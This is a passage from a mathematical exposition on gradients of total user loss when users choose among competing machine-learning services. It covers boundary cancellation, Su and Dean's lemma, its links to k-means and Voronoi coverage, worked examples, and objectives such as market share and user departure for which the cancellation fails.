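Here $t$ is the single parameter we vary, $\partial\Omega$ is the edge of the region $\Omega$, and $v_n$ is the speed at which the edge moves outwards, at right angles to itself. We ignore motion along the edge because it doesn't change the region. Cortés, Martínez and Bullo (2004), in *Spatially-distributed coverage optimization and control with limited-range interactions*, prove a version of this result for regions of the plane with piecewise smooth edges. They first require each region to contain a point that can be joined to every point on the edge by a straight line within the region, then extend the result to regions assembled from such pieces.

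For a user group, $g$ is the loss times the density of users, $\ell(x,\theta_i)\,p(x)$. So the edge part is this product times the speed of the boundary, integrated along the boundary.

We can get the speed from the fact that the boundary always sits where two losses tie. Suppose $t$ is one of the parameters of $\theta_i$. As $t$ changes, the point where $\ell(x,\theta_i)=\ell(x,\theta_j)$ has to shift by just enough to restore the tie, which gives

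$$v_n=-\,\frac{\partial \ell(x,\theta_i)/\partial t}{\big\|\nabla_x\ell(x,\theta_i)-\nabla_x\ell(x,\theta_j)\big\|}$$

for the speed at which group $i$ expands into group $j$. The group grows wherever the change in $t$ lowers the loss of service $i$ for users on the boundary. The denominator measures how quickly a preference for one service develops as we move away from the boundary. If it is small, many users are nearly indifferent, and a tiny improvement in one model moves the boundary a long way.

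### Why the edge parts of neighbouring groups cancel

Take two adjacent groups, $i$ and $j$, and let $\Gamma$ be the boundary they share. When it moves into group $j$ at speed $v_n$, the edge part for group $i$ is

$$+\int_\Gamma \ell(x,\theta_i)\,p(x)\,v_n(x)\,dS.$$

Seen from group $j$, the same boundary moves inwards at the same speed, so its edge part is

$$-\int_\Gamma \ell(x,\theta_j)\,p(x)\,v_n(x)\,dS.$$

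The total user loss contains both, and their sum is

$$\int_\Gamma\big[\ell(x,\theta_i)-\ell(x,\theta_j)\big]\,p(x)\,v_n(x)\,dS=0,$$

because the bracket is zero at every point of $\Gamma$. That is the definition of the boundary.

The edge parts cancel because group $i$ gains exactly the users that group $j$ loses, and those users have the same loss at either service. The density and the speed are therefore the same in both integrals, and assigning these users to one service instead of the other doesn't change the total. This holds for any density and speed. Moving a boundary through a crowded part of the population makes both edge parts larger, but their sum is still zero.

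The cancellation also holds at each point of the boundary, not just on average along it. Suppose users are spread evenly over a unit square, with services at $(0.3,\,0.5)$ and $(0.7,\,0.5)$ and squared distance as the loss. The boundary is the vertical line halfway across. If service 1 moves straight up, this line tilts about its midpoint, so service 1 gains users in the upper half and loses users in the lower half. At the top end, the boundary moves to the right at 1.25 times the speed of the service, and a user there has a loss of $0.2^2+0.5^2=0.29$ at either service. That point contributes $0.29\times1.25=0.3625$ per unit of length to the edge part of group 1 and $-0.3625$ to that of group 2.

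No other edges contribute. The outer edge of the population doesn't move, because the population is fixed. With three or more services, several groups may meet, but in the plane they do so only at isolated points, which have no length and so add nothing to an integral along the boundary.

Only the interior parts remain, and $\theta_i$ appears in the loss of group $i$ alone:

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}f(\Theta)=\int_{X_i(\Theta)}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell(x,\theta_i)\,p(x)\,dx=a_i(\Theta)\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_i(\Theta)}\big[\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell(x,\theta_i)\big].$$

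This is the loss term, and the distribution term of the total user loss is zero wherever the calculation is valid. For squared loss with a linearly shifting mean, the distribution term was zero only at a special point. The calculation assumes that the boundaries are smooth and move at finite speed, and a rigorous proof has to justify that assumption or do without it.

A service can therefore estimate the direction of its part of the gradient by averaging $\nabla\ell$ over its current users, without data from its competitors or a model of how users would react to a change. Its share $a_i$ affects only the length of the gradient. The other services' models affect the estimate only by helping determine who the current users are.

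### Two services on a line

Su and Dean use a market simple enough to work out by hand. Users are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the density is 1, and two services with $\theta_1<\theta_2$ have the loss $(x-\theta)^2$. The boundary lies halfway between them, at $m=(\theta_1+\theta_2)/2$, and the total user loss is

$$f(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\int_0^m(x-\theta_1)^2\,dx+\int_m^1(x-\theta_2)^2\,dx.$$

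Put the services at $\theta_1=0.3$ and $\theta_2=0.7$, which makes $m=0.5$, and vary $\theta_1$. The interior part for service 1 is

$$\int_0^{0.5}-2\,(x-0.3)\,dx=0.05.$$

The interior part for service 2 is zero, since its loss doesn't contain $\theta_1$.

The boundary moves at half the speed of $\theta_1$. The formula for $v_n$ gives the same speed, 0.5, because the loss of a user at 0.5 changes at rate $-0.4$ and the slopes of the two losses in $x$ differ by 0.8. That user has a loss of $0.2^2=0.04$ at either service, so the edge part is $0.04\times1\times0.5=0.02$ for service 1 and $-0.02$ for service 2.

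| Derivative in $\theta_1$ | Users of service 1 | Users of service 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interior part | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Edge part | +0.02 | −0.02 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.07 | −0.02 | 0.05 |

The total is 0.05, the same as if nobody had switched. The separate columns do change when users switch, so a service that counted only its own users' loss would get 0.07.

The edge part of 0.02 also shows why it helps to cancel the shares before differentiating. If we differentiate service 1's share and its average loss separately, the moving boundary affects both. The increase in share contributes about 0.0117. The average loss also rises, because the users who join are further from the service than most of those it already has, and this contributes the remaining 0.0083. The two pieces add up to 0.02, but neither looks like it would cancel with anything from service 2.

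To check the result without the moving-region rule, we can work out both integrals first and differentiate afterwards. Each service has users on two sides. On the outer side, users extend a distance of $\theta_1$ from service 1 and $1-\theta_2$ from service 2. On the inner side, they extend half the gap between the services. The integral of a squared distance from 0 to $r$ is $r^3/3$, so

$$f(\theta_1,\theta_2)=\frac{(\theta_2-\theta_1)^3}{12}+\frac{\theta_1^3}{3}+\frac{(1-\theta_2)^3}{3}.$$

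Su and Dean print a different-looking expression that expands to the same polynomial. The derivative in $\theta_1$ is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_1}=-\frac{(\theta_2-\theta_1)^2}{4}+\theta_1^2=-0.04+0.09=0.05,$$

which matches. This calculation includes every effect of the moving boundary, because $m$ was replaced by its formula before we differentiated.

Since the derivative is positive, gradient descent moves service 1 left towards 0.25, the average position of its current users. By symmetry, the derivative in $\theta_2$ is $-0.05$, so service 2 moves right.

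Users who choose at random pull the other way. A randomly chosen user is at 0.5 on average, so over the whole population the loss of service 1 has a derivative of $2\,(0.3-0.5)=-0.4$ in $\theta_1$. If a fifth of users choose at random ($\zeta=0.2$), service 1 receives half of them, and the derivative of the objective is

$$0.8\times0.05+0.2\times\tfrac12\times(-0.4)=0.04-0.04=0.$$

The positions 0.3 and 0.7 are then a stationary point. The edge parts still cancel, but they shrink to $\pm0.016$ because only the users who choose deliberately react to the boundary.

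### The same result for mailboxes and mobile sensors

Du, Faber and Gunzburger derived the cancellation in a 1999 survey of centroidal Voronoi tessellations, before the literature on performative prediction began. A Voronoi tessellation divides space among given points, so that each region contains the places closest to one of them. It is centroidal if each given point is the centre of mass of its region. One of the survey's examples is where to put mailboxes in a city if people use the nearest one and their inconvenience grows with the distance. The total inconvenience is the total user loss, with $x$ as a person's address and $\theta_i$ as the position of a mailbox.

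Their argument also separates the two roles of the parameters. They write the cost as a function of the given points and of the corners of the regions, as if one could choose the two independently, much as the decoupled risk separates $\Theta$ from $\Theta'$. They then show that the derivative with respect to the corners is zero at the true Voronoi regions, because the distances to two neighbouring points are equal on the face between their regions. For squared distance, what remains is

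$$2M_i\,(\theta_i-c_i),$$

where $M_i$ is the population of region $i$ and $c_i$ its centre of mass. For service 1 on the line this gives $2\times0.5\times(0.3-0.25)=0.05$ again. It also shows that the gradient vanishes exactly when every mailbox is at the centre of mass of the people who use it, provided that every region contains some people.

Robotics researchers used the result to position groups of mobile sensors. In *Coverage control for mobile sensing networks* (Cortés, Martínez and colleagues, 2002), each robot monitors the places closest to it, and its measurements get worse with distance. The paper credits Du and colleagues with showing that the gradient is the same as if the regions were fixed. Each robot can therefore work out which way to move using only its own region, without a central controller, for the same reason that a service needs only its own users to compute its gradient.

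In their limited-range paper, Cortés and colleagues write out the cancellation between neighbouring regions in full, and they also cover sensors whose performance drops suddenly at some distance. Suppose a sensor detects everything within a radius $R$ and nothing beyond it, and the aim is to cover as many events as possible. The interior part of the gradient is then zero, because moving the sensor slightly doesn't change how well it detects an event that stays within range. Where the ranges of two sensors overlap, the contributions from the boundary between their regions still cancel. The whole gradient comes from the part of the circle that no other sensor covers, because events there are detected on one side of the edge and missed on the other. If other sensors cover the whole circle, the sensor's gradient is zero, and a small move doesn't change the area covered.

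*A Lloyd-stabilized Voronoï particle method* (Després and Geshkovski, 2026) simulates fluids with particles that each carry a Voronoi region with moving edges. Without correction, the particles bunch together and many regions collapse. The method prevents this by moving each particle part of the way towards the centre of mass of its region after every time step. By the formula of Du and colleagues, this is a step against the gradient of the total squared distance, and computing it requires no information about how the edges will move.

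## Proving that the distribution term vanishes, and what the proof assumes

The edge parts of neighbouring groups cancel if the boundaries are smooth and move at finite speed. Su and Dean prove the result without that assumption. They track users rather than boundaries, and show that those who switch service when the models change by a small step alter the total user loss by too little to affect its gradient.

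### The lemma

Lemma 4.3 covers the objective in which a share $\zeta$ of users choose at random among the $k$ services. Writing $f_\zeta$ for that objective, the gradient for service $i$ is

$$\nabla_{\theta_i}f_\zeta(\Theta)=(1-\zeta)\,a_i(\Theta)\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}_i(\Theta)}[\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell(x,\theta_i)]+\frac{\zeta}{k}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}[\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell(x,\theta_i)].$$

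The second part is the ordinary gradient for the random users. The two parts are weighted in the same proportions as deliberate and random users in the service's own data. So the service can average $\nabla\ell$ over all its users, without knowing who chose at random, and the result points in the same direction as the service's part of the gradient.

The lemma holds for the sum over all services, but not for each service's term separately. Narang and colleagues reuse it for a market where some users always stay with a favourite platform, but their proof applies it to one service's term at a time. In the uniform example, this would give a slope of 0.05 for service 1's own term, when the true slope is 0.07. Their final formula is still correct because they also leave out the effect on the other services, and the two omissions cancel.

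The rest of the proof concerns deliberate users, so we can set $\zeta=0$ and return to the total user loss $f$.

### Users who stay and users who switch

Move the models a distance $\gamma$ in some direction $v$ of length 1, so that $\tilde\Theta=\Theta+\gamma v$. Let $F_\Theta(\tilde\Theta)$ be the fixed-partition surrogate, the total user loss if the models change to $\tilde\Theta$ but every user stays with the service they chose under $\Theta$. In the earlier notation this is $\mathrm{DPR}(\Theta,\tilde\Theta)$. The change in $f$ then splits into the same two brackets as for the shop:

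$$f(\tilde\Theta)-f(\Theta)=\big[F_\Theta(\tilde\Theta)-F_\Theta(\Theta)\big]+\big[f(\tilde\Theta)-F_\Theta(\tilde\Theta)\big].$$

In the first bracket the groups are fixed, so the derivative passes inside the integral and gives the loss term.

Users who stay drop out of the second bracket, because both of its terms count the same loss for them. A user who switches from service $i$ to service $j$ contributes $\ell(x,\tilde\theta_j)-\ell(x,\tilde\theta_i)$, which is zero or negative, since the user now prefers $j$. (In the printed proof this part changes sign between two lines. That does no harm, because Su and Dean then bound its absolute value.)

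To see how large the difference can be, suppose the loss is $L$-Lipschitz in the parameters, which means that moving a model by a distance $\gamma$ changes any user's loss by at most $L\gamma$. Then

$$\ell(x,\tilde\theta_i)-\ell(x,\tilde\theta_j)=\underbrace{\ell(x,\tilde\theta_i)-\ell(x,\theta_i)}_{\le L\gamma}+\underbrace{\ell(x,\theta_i)-\ell(x,\theta_j)}_{\le 0}+\underbrace{\ell(x,\theta_j)-\ell(x,\tilde\theta_j)}_{\le L\gamma}\le 2L\gamma.$$

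The middle difference can't be positive because the user chose $i$ before the step. So nobody gains more than $2L\gamma$ by switching, and the second bracket is at most $2L\gamma$ times the share of users who switch. Dividing by $\gamma$ leaves

$$\frac{\big|f(\tilde\Theta)-F_\Theta(\tilde\Theta)\big|}{\gamma}\le 2L\cdot\Pr(\text{user switches}).$$

It remains to show that the share of switchers goes to zero. By the same reasoning, if a user switches from $i$ to $j$, their losses under $i$ and $j$ differed by at most $2L\gamma$ before the step. As $\gamma$ goes to zero, the set of users who meet this bound shrinks to those whose two losses are exactly equal. If these tied users make up a zero share of the population, the share of switchers goes to zero, and so does the right-hand side. Then $f$ has the same derivative in direction $v$ as the surrogate.

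This holds for every direction $v$, and the derivative is linear in $v$. Since $f$ is also Lipschitz, it has a gradient.

### The limit in the uniform example

In the earlier example, users are spread evenly on a line, with services at 0.3 and 0.7. If $\theta_1$ rises by 0.1, the boundary moves from 0.5 to 0.55 and 5% of users switch to service 1. A user just above 0.5 now has a loss of 0.01 instead of 0.04, a saving of 0.03. The saving falls linearly to zero at the new boundary, so it averages 0.015. Switching by 5% of users therefore contributes −0.00075 to the change in loss, or −0.0075 per unit of step.

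For a general step $h$, a share $h/2$ of users switch and the largest saving is $0.4h-h^2$. The switchers therefore contribute

$$-\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac h2\,(0.4h-h^2)=-0.1h^2+0.25h^3.$$

| Step in $\theta_1$ | Users who switch | Change per unit of step if nobody switched | Switchers' contribution per unit of step | Actual change per unit of step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | 0.1 | −0.0075 | 0.0925 |
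| 0.01 | 0.5% | 0.055 | −0.000975 | 0.054025 |
| 0.001 | 0.05% | 0.0505 | −0.00009975 | 0.05040025 |
| limit | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

The contribution vanishes because each switcher's saving shrinks along with the step. The share of switchers per unit of step stays at ½ in every row.

### Where the argument comes from

The proof began in work on k-means, which sorts data points into $k$ clusters by assigning each to the nearest of $k$ centres. Its objective is the sum of the squared distances from each point to its centre. If the points are users and the centres are models, this sum is the total user loss.

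Bottou and Bengio (1995), in *Convergence Properties of the K-Means Algorithms*, derived k-means as gradient descent on that cost for a finite dataset. The moving boundaries are easy to handle in this case. If no point is exactly tied between centres, each point is closest to one centre by some positive margin, and because the dataset is finite, there is a smallest margin. Any small enough step therefore leaves every point assigned to the same centre.

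With a continuous population, someone switches at every step, however small. Dasgupta, Mahajan and So (2022), in *Convergence of online k-means*, point out that the finite result doesn't carry over trivially, because there are infinitely many ways to divide a continuous space. They prove the continuous case in Lemma 3.1 by separating the points that stay from those that switch. Su and Dean use a similar technique, with a general loss in place of squared distance.

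The k-means version needs an extra assumption because squared distance isn't Lipschitz when points can lie arbitrarily far away. The bound on a switcher's gap therefore grows with the point's distance from the origin. Dasgupta and colleagues assume that the population has a finite second moment (a finite average squared distance from the origin), which keeps the average of these bounds finite. Their only other assumptions are that the population has a density and that the centres are distinct.

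The moving-region calculation also gives a shorter proof, but the theorem behind it requires regions that vary smoothly. The proof by switchers works even if a boundary has corners or moves infinitely fast.

### A surrogate that lies above the true loss and touches it

In the example, the surrogate overestimates the loss. At $\theta_1=0.4$ and $\theta_2=0.7$, the total loss is about 0.03333 if everyone stays in their old group and about 0.03258 if they can choose. The difference of 0.00075 is the reduction in loss for the people who switch.

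This is true in general. For any models $\Theta$ and any others $\Theta'$ that determine the groups,

$$f(\Theta)\le F_{\Theta'}(\Theta),\qquad f(\Theta)=F_\Theta(\Theta).$$

A user's loss at an assigned service can't be lower than the loss at the best one, and the two are equal if the assigned service is the best one.

These two facts give the gradient. The difference $F_\Theta-f$ is never negative and is zero at the current models, so it has a minimum there. If $f is differentiable at that point, the gradient of the difference is zero, and both functions have the same gradient. *A fully backward representation of semilinear PDEs* (2021) gives a short proof of this kind for the largest of a family of functions instead of the smallest. But this argument assumes that $f$ is differentiable, which the proof by switchers establishes.

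We can also hold the models fixed and move only the groups. Since users have already picked their best service, any other assignment leaves the total the same or higher. So the decoupled risk $\mathrm{DPR}(\Theta',\Theta)$, as a function of $\Theta'$, is lowest at $\Theta'=\Theta$, and the distribution term is its slope at that lowest point. In the example, forcing the boundary to a position $m'$ while the services stay at 0.3 and 0.7 gives a total of

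$$0.02333\ldots+0.4\,(m'-0.5)^2.$$

A boundary at 0.55 would cost an extra 0.001, but the slope at 0.5 is zero.

The bound is useful for designing algorithms, too. Bottou and Bengio minimise the surrogate while holding the assignments fixed, then reassign the points. The cost can't rise in either step, so it can't rise over a whole round. Su and Dean derive a similar guarantee for gradient steps. If the gradient of the loss changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance in the parameters, then

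$$f(\tilde\Theta)\le f(\Theta)+\nabla f(\Theta)^\top(\tilde\Theta-\Theta)+\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\|\tilde\Theta-\Theta\|^2.$$

Therefore, unless the exact gradient is zero, a step against it with step size below $2/\beta$ lowers the total user loss, no matter how many users switch during the step.

### The derivative of a minimum

A shorter proof starts from the other way of writing the total user loss:

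$$f(\Theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\big[\min_i\ell(x,\theta_i)\big].$$

If one service is strictly best for a user, it stays best after a small enough step, so the user's minimum loss across services has the same derivative as that service's loss. Economists call this the envelope theorem. When someone makes the best choice, a small change in circumstances affects their outcome directly, but the resulting change in their choice has no first-order effect on that outcome.

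Older versions of the theorem required the set of choices to be convex and to have some topological structure, but a list of $k$ services isn't convex. Milgrom and Segal (2002) showed in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets* that the formula holds for any set of choices, wherever the best achievable value is differentiable.

A theorem that Danskin published in 1966 also covers ties. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states it for a maximum over a compact set, and any finite list is compact. For a minimum, the derivative in direction $v$ is the smallest of the derivatives of the tied options. Averaged over users, this gives

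$$f'(\Theta;v)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p}\Big[\min_{i\in T(x)} v_i^\top\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell(x,\theta_i)\Big],$$

where $T(x)$ is the set of services that tie for the lowest loss for user $x$, and $v_i$ is the part of the step that moves service $i$. Taking the derivative inside the average is legitimate because no user's loss changes faster than $L$ per unit of step.

If almost every user has a single best service, the minimum inside the expectation has only one candidate, and the expression reduces to Lemma 4.3. This argument also proves differentiability. *Barycentric Weak Inner-Product Gromov-Wasserstein* (2026) adds that the minimum is still differentiable at a tie if all the tied options have the same gradient.

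### Identical models

Su and Dean's Assumption 1 is that no two services have the same model. Without it, the formula can fail. If both services are at 0.5 in the uniform example, each user has the same loss at either one. If users then split at random, the average gradient at each service is zero, so the point appears stationary under the formula.

Danskin's expression instead gives a total user loss that falls at a rate of 0.25 if service 1 moves right. The users above 0.5 follow it and their loss falls, while the users below 0.5 stay with service 2 and their loss doesn't change. By symmetry, the total falls at the same rate if service 1 moves left. Moving by 0.1 in either direction lowers the total from about 0.083 to about 0.063. The point that looked stationary is on a sharp ridge of the total loss, between the best arrangement, with the services at 0.25 and 0.75, and the same arrangement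 with the services swapped.

For k-means, it is enough that the centres start out distinct. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that they then stay distinct with probability 1, provided that each update moves a centre some fraction of the way towards a data point in its own cluster.

### Users who tie exactly

Different models don't guarantee that ties are rare. Keep the services at 0.3 and 0.7, but suppose that 10% of users sit exactly at 0.5, with the other 90% spread evenly as before. If service 1 moves right, the tied users join it and their loss falls at a rate of 0.4. If it moves left, they use service 2 and their loss stays the same. The slope of $f$ in $\theta_1$ is therefore

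$$0.9\times0.05-0.1\times0.4=0.005$$

to the right of 0.3 and $0.9\times0.05=0.045$ to the left. The function has a kink at 0.3, so it has no gradient there. The formula gives 0.005 if we assign the tied users to service 1 and 0.045 if we assign them to service 2. If we split them evenly it gives 0.025, which is the slope on neither side.

Ties like this can arise even when no one is at a special point. Suppose two services copy the same base model and adjust only the part that handles business customers. Their models differ, but every private customer has the same loss under both. The statement of Lemma 4.3 doesn't mention this case, but the proof excludes it at the step where the set of switchers shrinks to a set of measure zero.

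Kinks of this kind always point upwards, because $f$ is an average of minimums. By Danskin's expression, the derivatives in two opposite directions add up to zero or less, and the sum is strictly negative if the line along those directions crosses a kink. At a local minimum neither derivative can be negative, so both must be zero, and the kink can't be a local minimum. Gradient descent might still stall at a kink if it breaks ties badly.

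### Users who are nearly indifferent

Assumption 6 limits how many users are close to a tie. For any two different models $\theta$ and $\theta'$, the set

$$S_d=\{x:\ |\ell(x,\theta)-\ell(x,\theta')|<d\}$$

must have a volume of at most $d$ once $d$ is small enough.

Taken literally, this fails even in the uniform example. The two losses differ by $0.8\,|x-0.5|$, so the nearly indifferent users fill an interval of width $2.5d$. The proof still works if the volume is at most a constant times $d$, and the version by Narang and colleagues includes such a constant.

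Narang and colleagues write that the assumption allows differentiation "without boundary terms". It is sufficient for that but stronger than necessary, because the proof by switchers requires only that the share of nearly indifferent users goes to zero at some rate.

We can separate the two conditions by keeping the users evenly spread and changing the loss to $(g(x)-\theta)^2$, with $g(x)=0.5+4(x-0.5)^3$. Because $g$ is nearly flat around 0.5, many users there have almost the same loss from services at 0.3 and 0.7. For $d=0.001$, about 14% of users have losses that differ by less than $d$. This share shrinks only like the cube root of $d$, so no constant multiple of $d$ bounds it as $d$ approaches zero, and the assumption fails.

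The gradient formula still holds, because the contribution from users who switch still goes to zero as the step shrinks, though slowly. If $\theta_1$ rises by 0.001, 5% of users switch, a hundred times as many as in the original example, and they contribute about −0.015 per unit of step. If it rises by 0.000001, 0.5% switch and contribute about −0.0015.

Exact ties can also violate Assumption 6 without invalidating the formula. Suppose a loss is zero, with zero gradient, for every user whom a model serves well enough. Two good but different models then tie for a large part of the population. For those users, the loss has zero gradient at both models, so there is no kink and the formula holds.

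### What the gradient needs and what convergence needs

The gradient formula requires much less than the six assumptions Su and Dean make. They assume more because they also prove that MSGD, in which only the service that the arriving user chooses updates its model, converges to stationary points.

| Su and Dean's assumption | Needed for the gradient formula | Needed for their convergence theorem |
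|---|---|---|
| 1. No two models are identical | Yes, unless the tied gradients are zero | Yes |
| 2. The loss is non-negative, convex, differentiable, Lipschitz and smooth | Differentiable and Lipschitz only | Yes |
| 3. The squared step sizes have a finite sum | No | Yes |
| 4. The stationary points form a compact set | No | Yes |
| 5. The population has a continuous density and bounded support | No, if exact ties have zero share | Yes |
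| 6. The volume of nearly indifferent users is at most $d$ | Only that exact ties have zero share | Yes |

The k-means result shows that even the Lipschitz condition can be weaker. The bound on each user's gradient only needs to have a finite average near the current models.

In the convergence proof, Assumption 6 ensures that a service's share of users changes at most in proportion to the change in the models. The proof needs this bound because a service learns only from the users it receives, and its share could otherwise collapse suddenly while its gradient is still large. The example with the flat region has a valid gradient but lacks this property, since a step of 0.001 moves 5% of users.

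### The second derivative does depend on the boundary

The distribution term vanishes only to first order. In the uniform example, the first derivative of the total user loss is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta_1}=\int_0^m-2\,(x-\theta_1)\,dx,$$

where $m$ is still the moving boundary. Differentiating again gives an interior part of $2m=1.0$ and an edge part. At the boundary the integrand is $-2\,(0.5-0.3)=-0.4$, and the boundary moves at speed 0.5, so the edge part is −0.2 and the second derivative is 0.8. This time nothing cancels it, because the loss of service 2 doesn't contain $\theta_1$.

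Su and Dean work out all the second derivatives for this example. At 0.3 and 0.7 they are

$$\nabla^2f=\begin{pmatrix}0.8&-0.2\\-0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix},\qquad\text{compared with}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

for a fixed partition. The entries of −0.2 off the diagonal mean that moving one service changes the other's gradient, by changing which users it has.

For a single parameter $t$ of service $i$ and a smooth boundary $\Gamma$ with service $j$, the speed formula from the moving-region calculation gives the correction in general:

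$$-\int_\Gamma\frac{\big(\partial\ell(x,\theta_i)/\partial t\big)^2}{\big\|\nabla_x\ell(x,\theta_i)-\nabla_x\ell(x,\theta_j)\big\|}\;p(x)\,dS.$$

It is never positive, which is consistent with a surrogate that touches the true loss from above. It can be large when two services are similar, because the denominator is then small. In the earlier unit square example, with services at $(0.3,0.5)$ and $(0.7,0.5)$, the fixed partition gives a second derivative of 1 for vertical moves of service 1, while the true value is about 0.58. If the services are at $(0.45,0.5)$ and $(0.55,0.5)$ instead, the fixed partition still gives 1, but the true value is about −0.67, so even the sign is wrong.

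This matters for Newton's method, which chooses each step by dividing the gradient by the second derivative or, in several dimensions, multiplying it by the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. Suppose service 1 moves from 0.3 while service 2 stays at 0.7. The step ends at 0.25 with a second derivative of 1.0, and at 0.2375 with the correct value of 0.8, which is closer to service 1's best position of about 0.2333.

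Suppose both services move, starting from 0.3 and 0.8. Newton's method with a fixed partition takes them to 0.275 and 0.775, the average positions of their current users. This step is a round of k-means, and in this example each further round halves the remaining distance to the optimum at 0.25 and 0.75. Newton's method with the full Hessian takes them to about 0.252 and 0.747 in a single step.

Bottou and Bengio nevertheless prove that k-means is Newton's method on a finite dataset. The matrix of second derivatives then contains only the number of points in each cluster, because a small movement of the boundary usually crosses no points. The boundary's effect appears instead as jumps in the gradient. With $n$ evenly spaced users and the average loss as the objective, the gradient for service 1 changes by about $-0.4/n$ whenever the boundary passes a user near 0.5. The boundary passes about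 $n/2$ users per unit change in $\theta_1$, so the jumps add up to the missing −0.2. On a large dataset, a Newton step that ignores the boundary is exact only if it is too short for any user to switch services.

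## Cases in which the distribution term does not vanish

The distribution term of the total user loss vanishes because users switch service exactly where two services give them the same loss. This depends on users choosing by the same quantity that the objective adds up, and on the objective still including them after they switch. For other objectives or kinds of behaviour, the distribution term is usually not zero if the people whose behaviour shifts the data optimise a different quantity from the one in the objective, or if the objective leaves out some of the people who move.

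### The alignment test as a formula

Let $c_i(x)$ be the amount that user $x$ adds to the objective while using service $i$. For the total user loss this is $\ell(x,\theta_i)$, but it could be anything. The calculation with moving boundaries works as before and gives

$$\text{distribution term}=\sum_{i<j}\int_{\Gamma_{ij}}\big[c_i(x)-c_j(x)\big]\,p(x)\,v_n(x)\,dS,$$

where $\Gamma_{ij}$ is the boundary between groups $i$ and $j$, and $v_n$ is the speed at which group $i$ expands into group $j$. The users' preferences determine where the boundary lies, and the objective determines the bracket. The term vanishes if the bracket is zero wherever users are indifferent.

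The distribution term can also vanish when the objective differs from the users' loss. For example, a regulator who cares most about badly served users might add up the squares of all users' losses. Equal losses have equal squares, so the distribution term is still zero. It also stays zero if the regulator gives some users more weight than others, as long as a user's weight doesn't depend on the service they choose.

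The shop fails the test because shoppers don't try to maximise its revenue. In a market with several services, the gradient of one service's objective can have a distribution term even when users minimise their own loss.

### One service's own objective

In the earlier uniform example, with services at 0.3 and 0.7 and the boundary at 0.5, suppose service 1 minimizes only its own loss, the part of the total user loss that falls on its users. Then $c_1=\ell(x,\theta_1)$ and $c_2=0$, because a user who leaves service 1 no longer counts in its objective. The distribution term is therefore the edge part computed earlier, 0.02, which raises the derivative from 0.05 to 0.07.

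The average loss per user divides the own loss by the service's share $a_1$. With $A_1$ for this average, the quotient rule gives

$$\text{distribution term}=\frac{1}{a_1}\int_{\Gamma}\big[\ell(x,\theta_1)-A_1\big]\,p(x)\,v_n(x)\,dS.$$

A new user raises the average loss only if their own loss is above it. Here the average is about 0.0233 and the loss at the boundary is 0.04, so the distribution term is about 0.0167.

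For market share, each user of service 1 counts as 1 and everyone else as 0. These values don't depend on the models, so the loss term is zero and the whole derivative comes from the moving boundary.

| Quantity, differentiated in $\theta_1$ | Loss term | Distribution term | Full derivative | Best position for service 1 if service 2 stays at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total user loss | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.233 |
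| Own loss | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.183 (a local minimum) |
| Average loss per user | 0.10 | 0.0167 | 0.1167 | 0.2 |
| Market share | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | just below 0.7 |

All three losses favour moving left, though by different amounts. A service that wants market share should move right instead, until it sits next to its competitor and has almost 70% of the users. If it estimated its gradient from the loss term alone, it would get zero and stay where it is.

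Own loss is a strange goal because a service can reduce it to zero by having no users. Service 1 would do this at a position of −0.7, where it would lose everyone to service 2. Dividing own loss by the service's share of users removes this solution, but the service can still lower its average loss by losing users whose loss is above average, so its best position is 0.2 rather than 0.233.

Su and Dean mention market share as a possible objective for future work. They expect it to lead to explicit competition between services, instead of the simple independent updates in their paper. A service that pursues market share needs to know how many users are near the boundary and how fast the boundary moves. Both depend on its competitors' models.

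A service can also be unable to estimate an objective that has no distribution term. Narang and colleagues assume that each service wants a low average loss over the whole population, including people who use other services. The population is fixed, so the distribution term is zero. For service 1, the derivative is −0.4 over the whole population but +0.10 over its current users. If the service used only its own data, it would move in the wrong direction, because its users are not a random sample of the population.

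### Users who leave altogether

Some users who are unhappy with a service don't switch to another one but stop using any. Suppose there is a single service at $\theta=0.1$, with users spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a user leaves if their squared distance to the service exceeds 0.04. The remaining users are those between 0 and 0.3. Averaging the gradient over them and multiplying by their share gives the loss term:

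$$\int_0^{0.3}-2\,(x-0.1)\,dx=-0.03.$$

A step against this gradient moves the service right, towards the middle of its users. But if the objective counts only the users who remain, it equals

$$\int_0^{\theta+0.2}(x-\theta)^2\,dx=\frac{0.008+\theta^3}{3},$$

and its derivative at 0.1 is $\theta^2=+0.01$. The sign has changed. Moving right brings in users at the edge, each with a loss of 0.04, and these outweigh the improvement for existing users. Gradient descent would therefore move the service left, away from most of the population, and so reward it for shedding users.

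We can correct this by treating departure as one more option and assigning a loss of 0.04 to everyone who has left. The objective is then the average of $\min\{(x-\theta)^2,\,0.04\}$ over the whole population. Users at the edge now contribute the same loss whether they stay or leave, so the distribution term is zero and the derivative is −0.03 again. Gradient descent then moves the service to 0.2, where it serves 40% of the population instead of 30%.

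The charge has to match the loss at which people leave. If they leave at a loss of $\tau$ and the objective charges $c$ for each departure, then

$$\text{distribution term}=\int_{\text{edge}}(\tau-c)\,p(x)\,v_n(x)\,dS,$$

with $v_n$ now the speed at which the group of remaining users expands. In the example, a charge of 0.10 would make the distribution term −0.06 and the full derivative −0.09. Such a charge could make sense for a medical app, if patients who stop using it come to more harm than they expect. The objective then disagrees with the patients about how bad leaving is, and the distribution term measures the effect of this disagreement.

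Averaging over the remaining users doesn't solve the problem either. At $\theta=0.1$ their average loss is 0.01, the lowest value for any position between 0 and 1, even though 70% of the population has left. At $\theta=0.2$ more users remain, but their average loss is higher, about 0.0133.

### Groups that shrink over time

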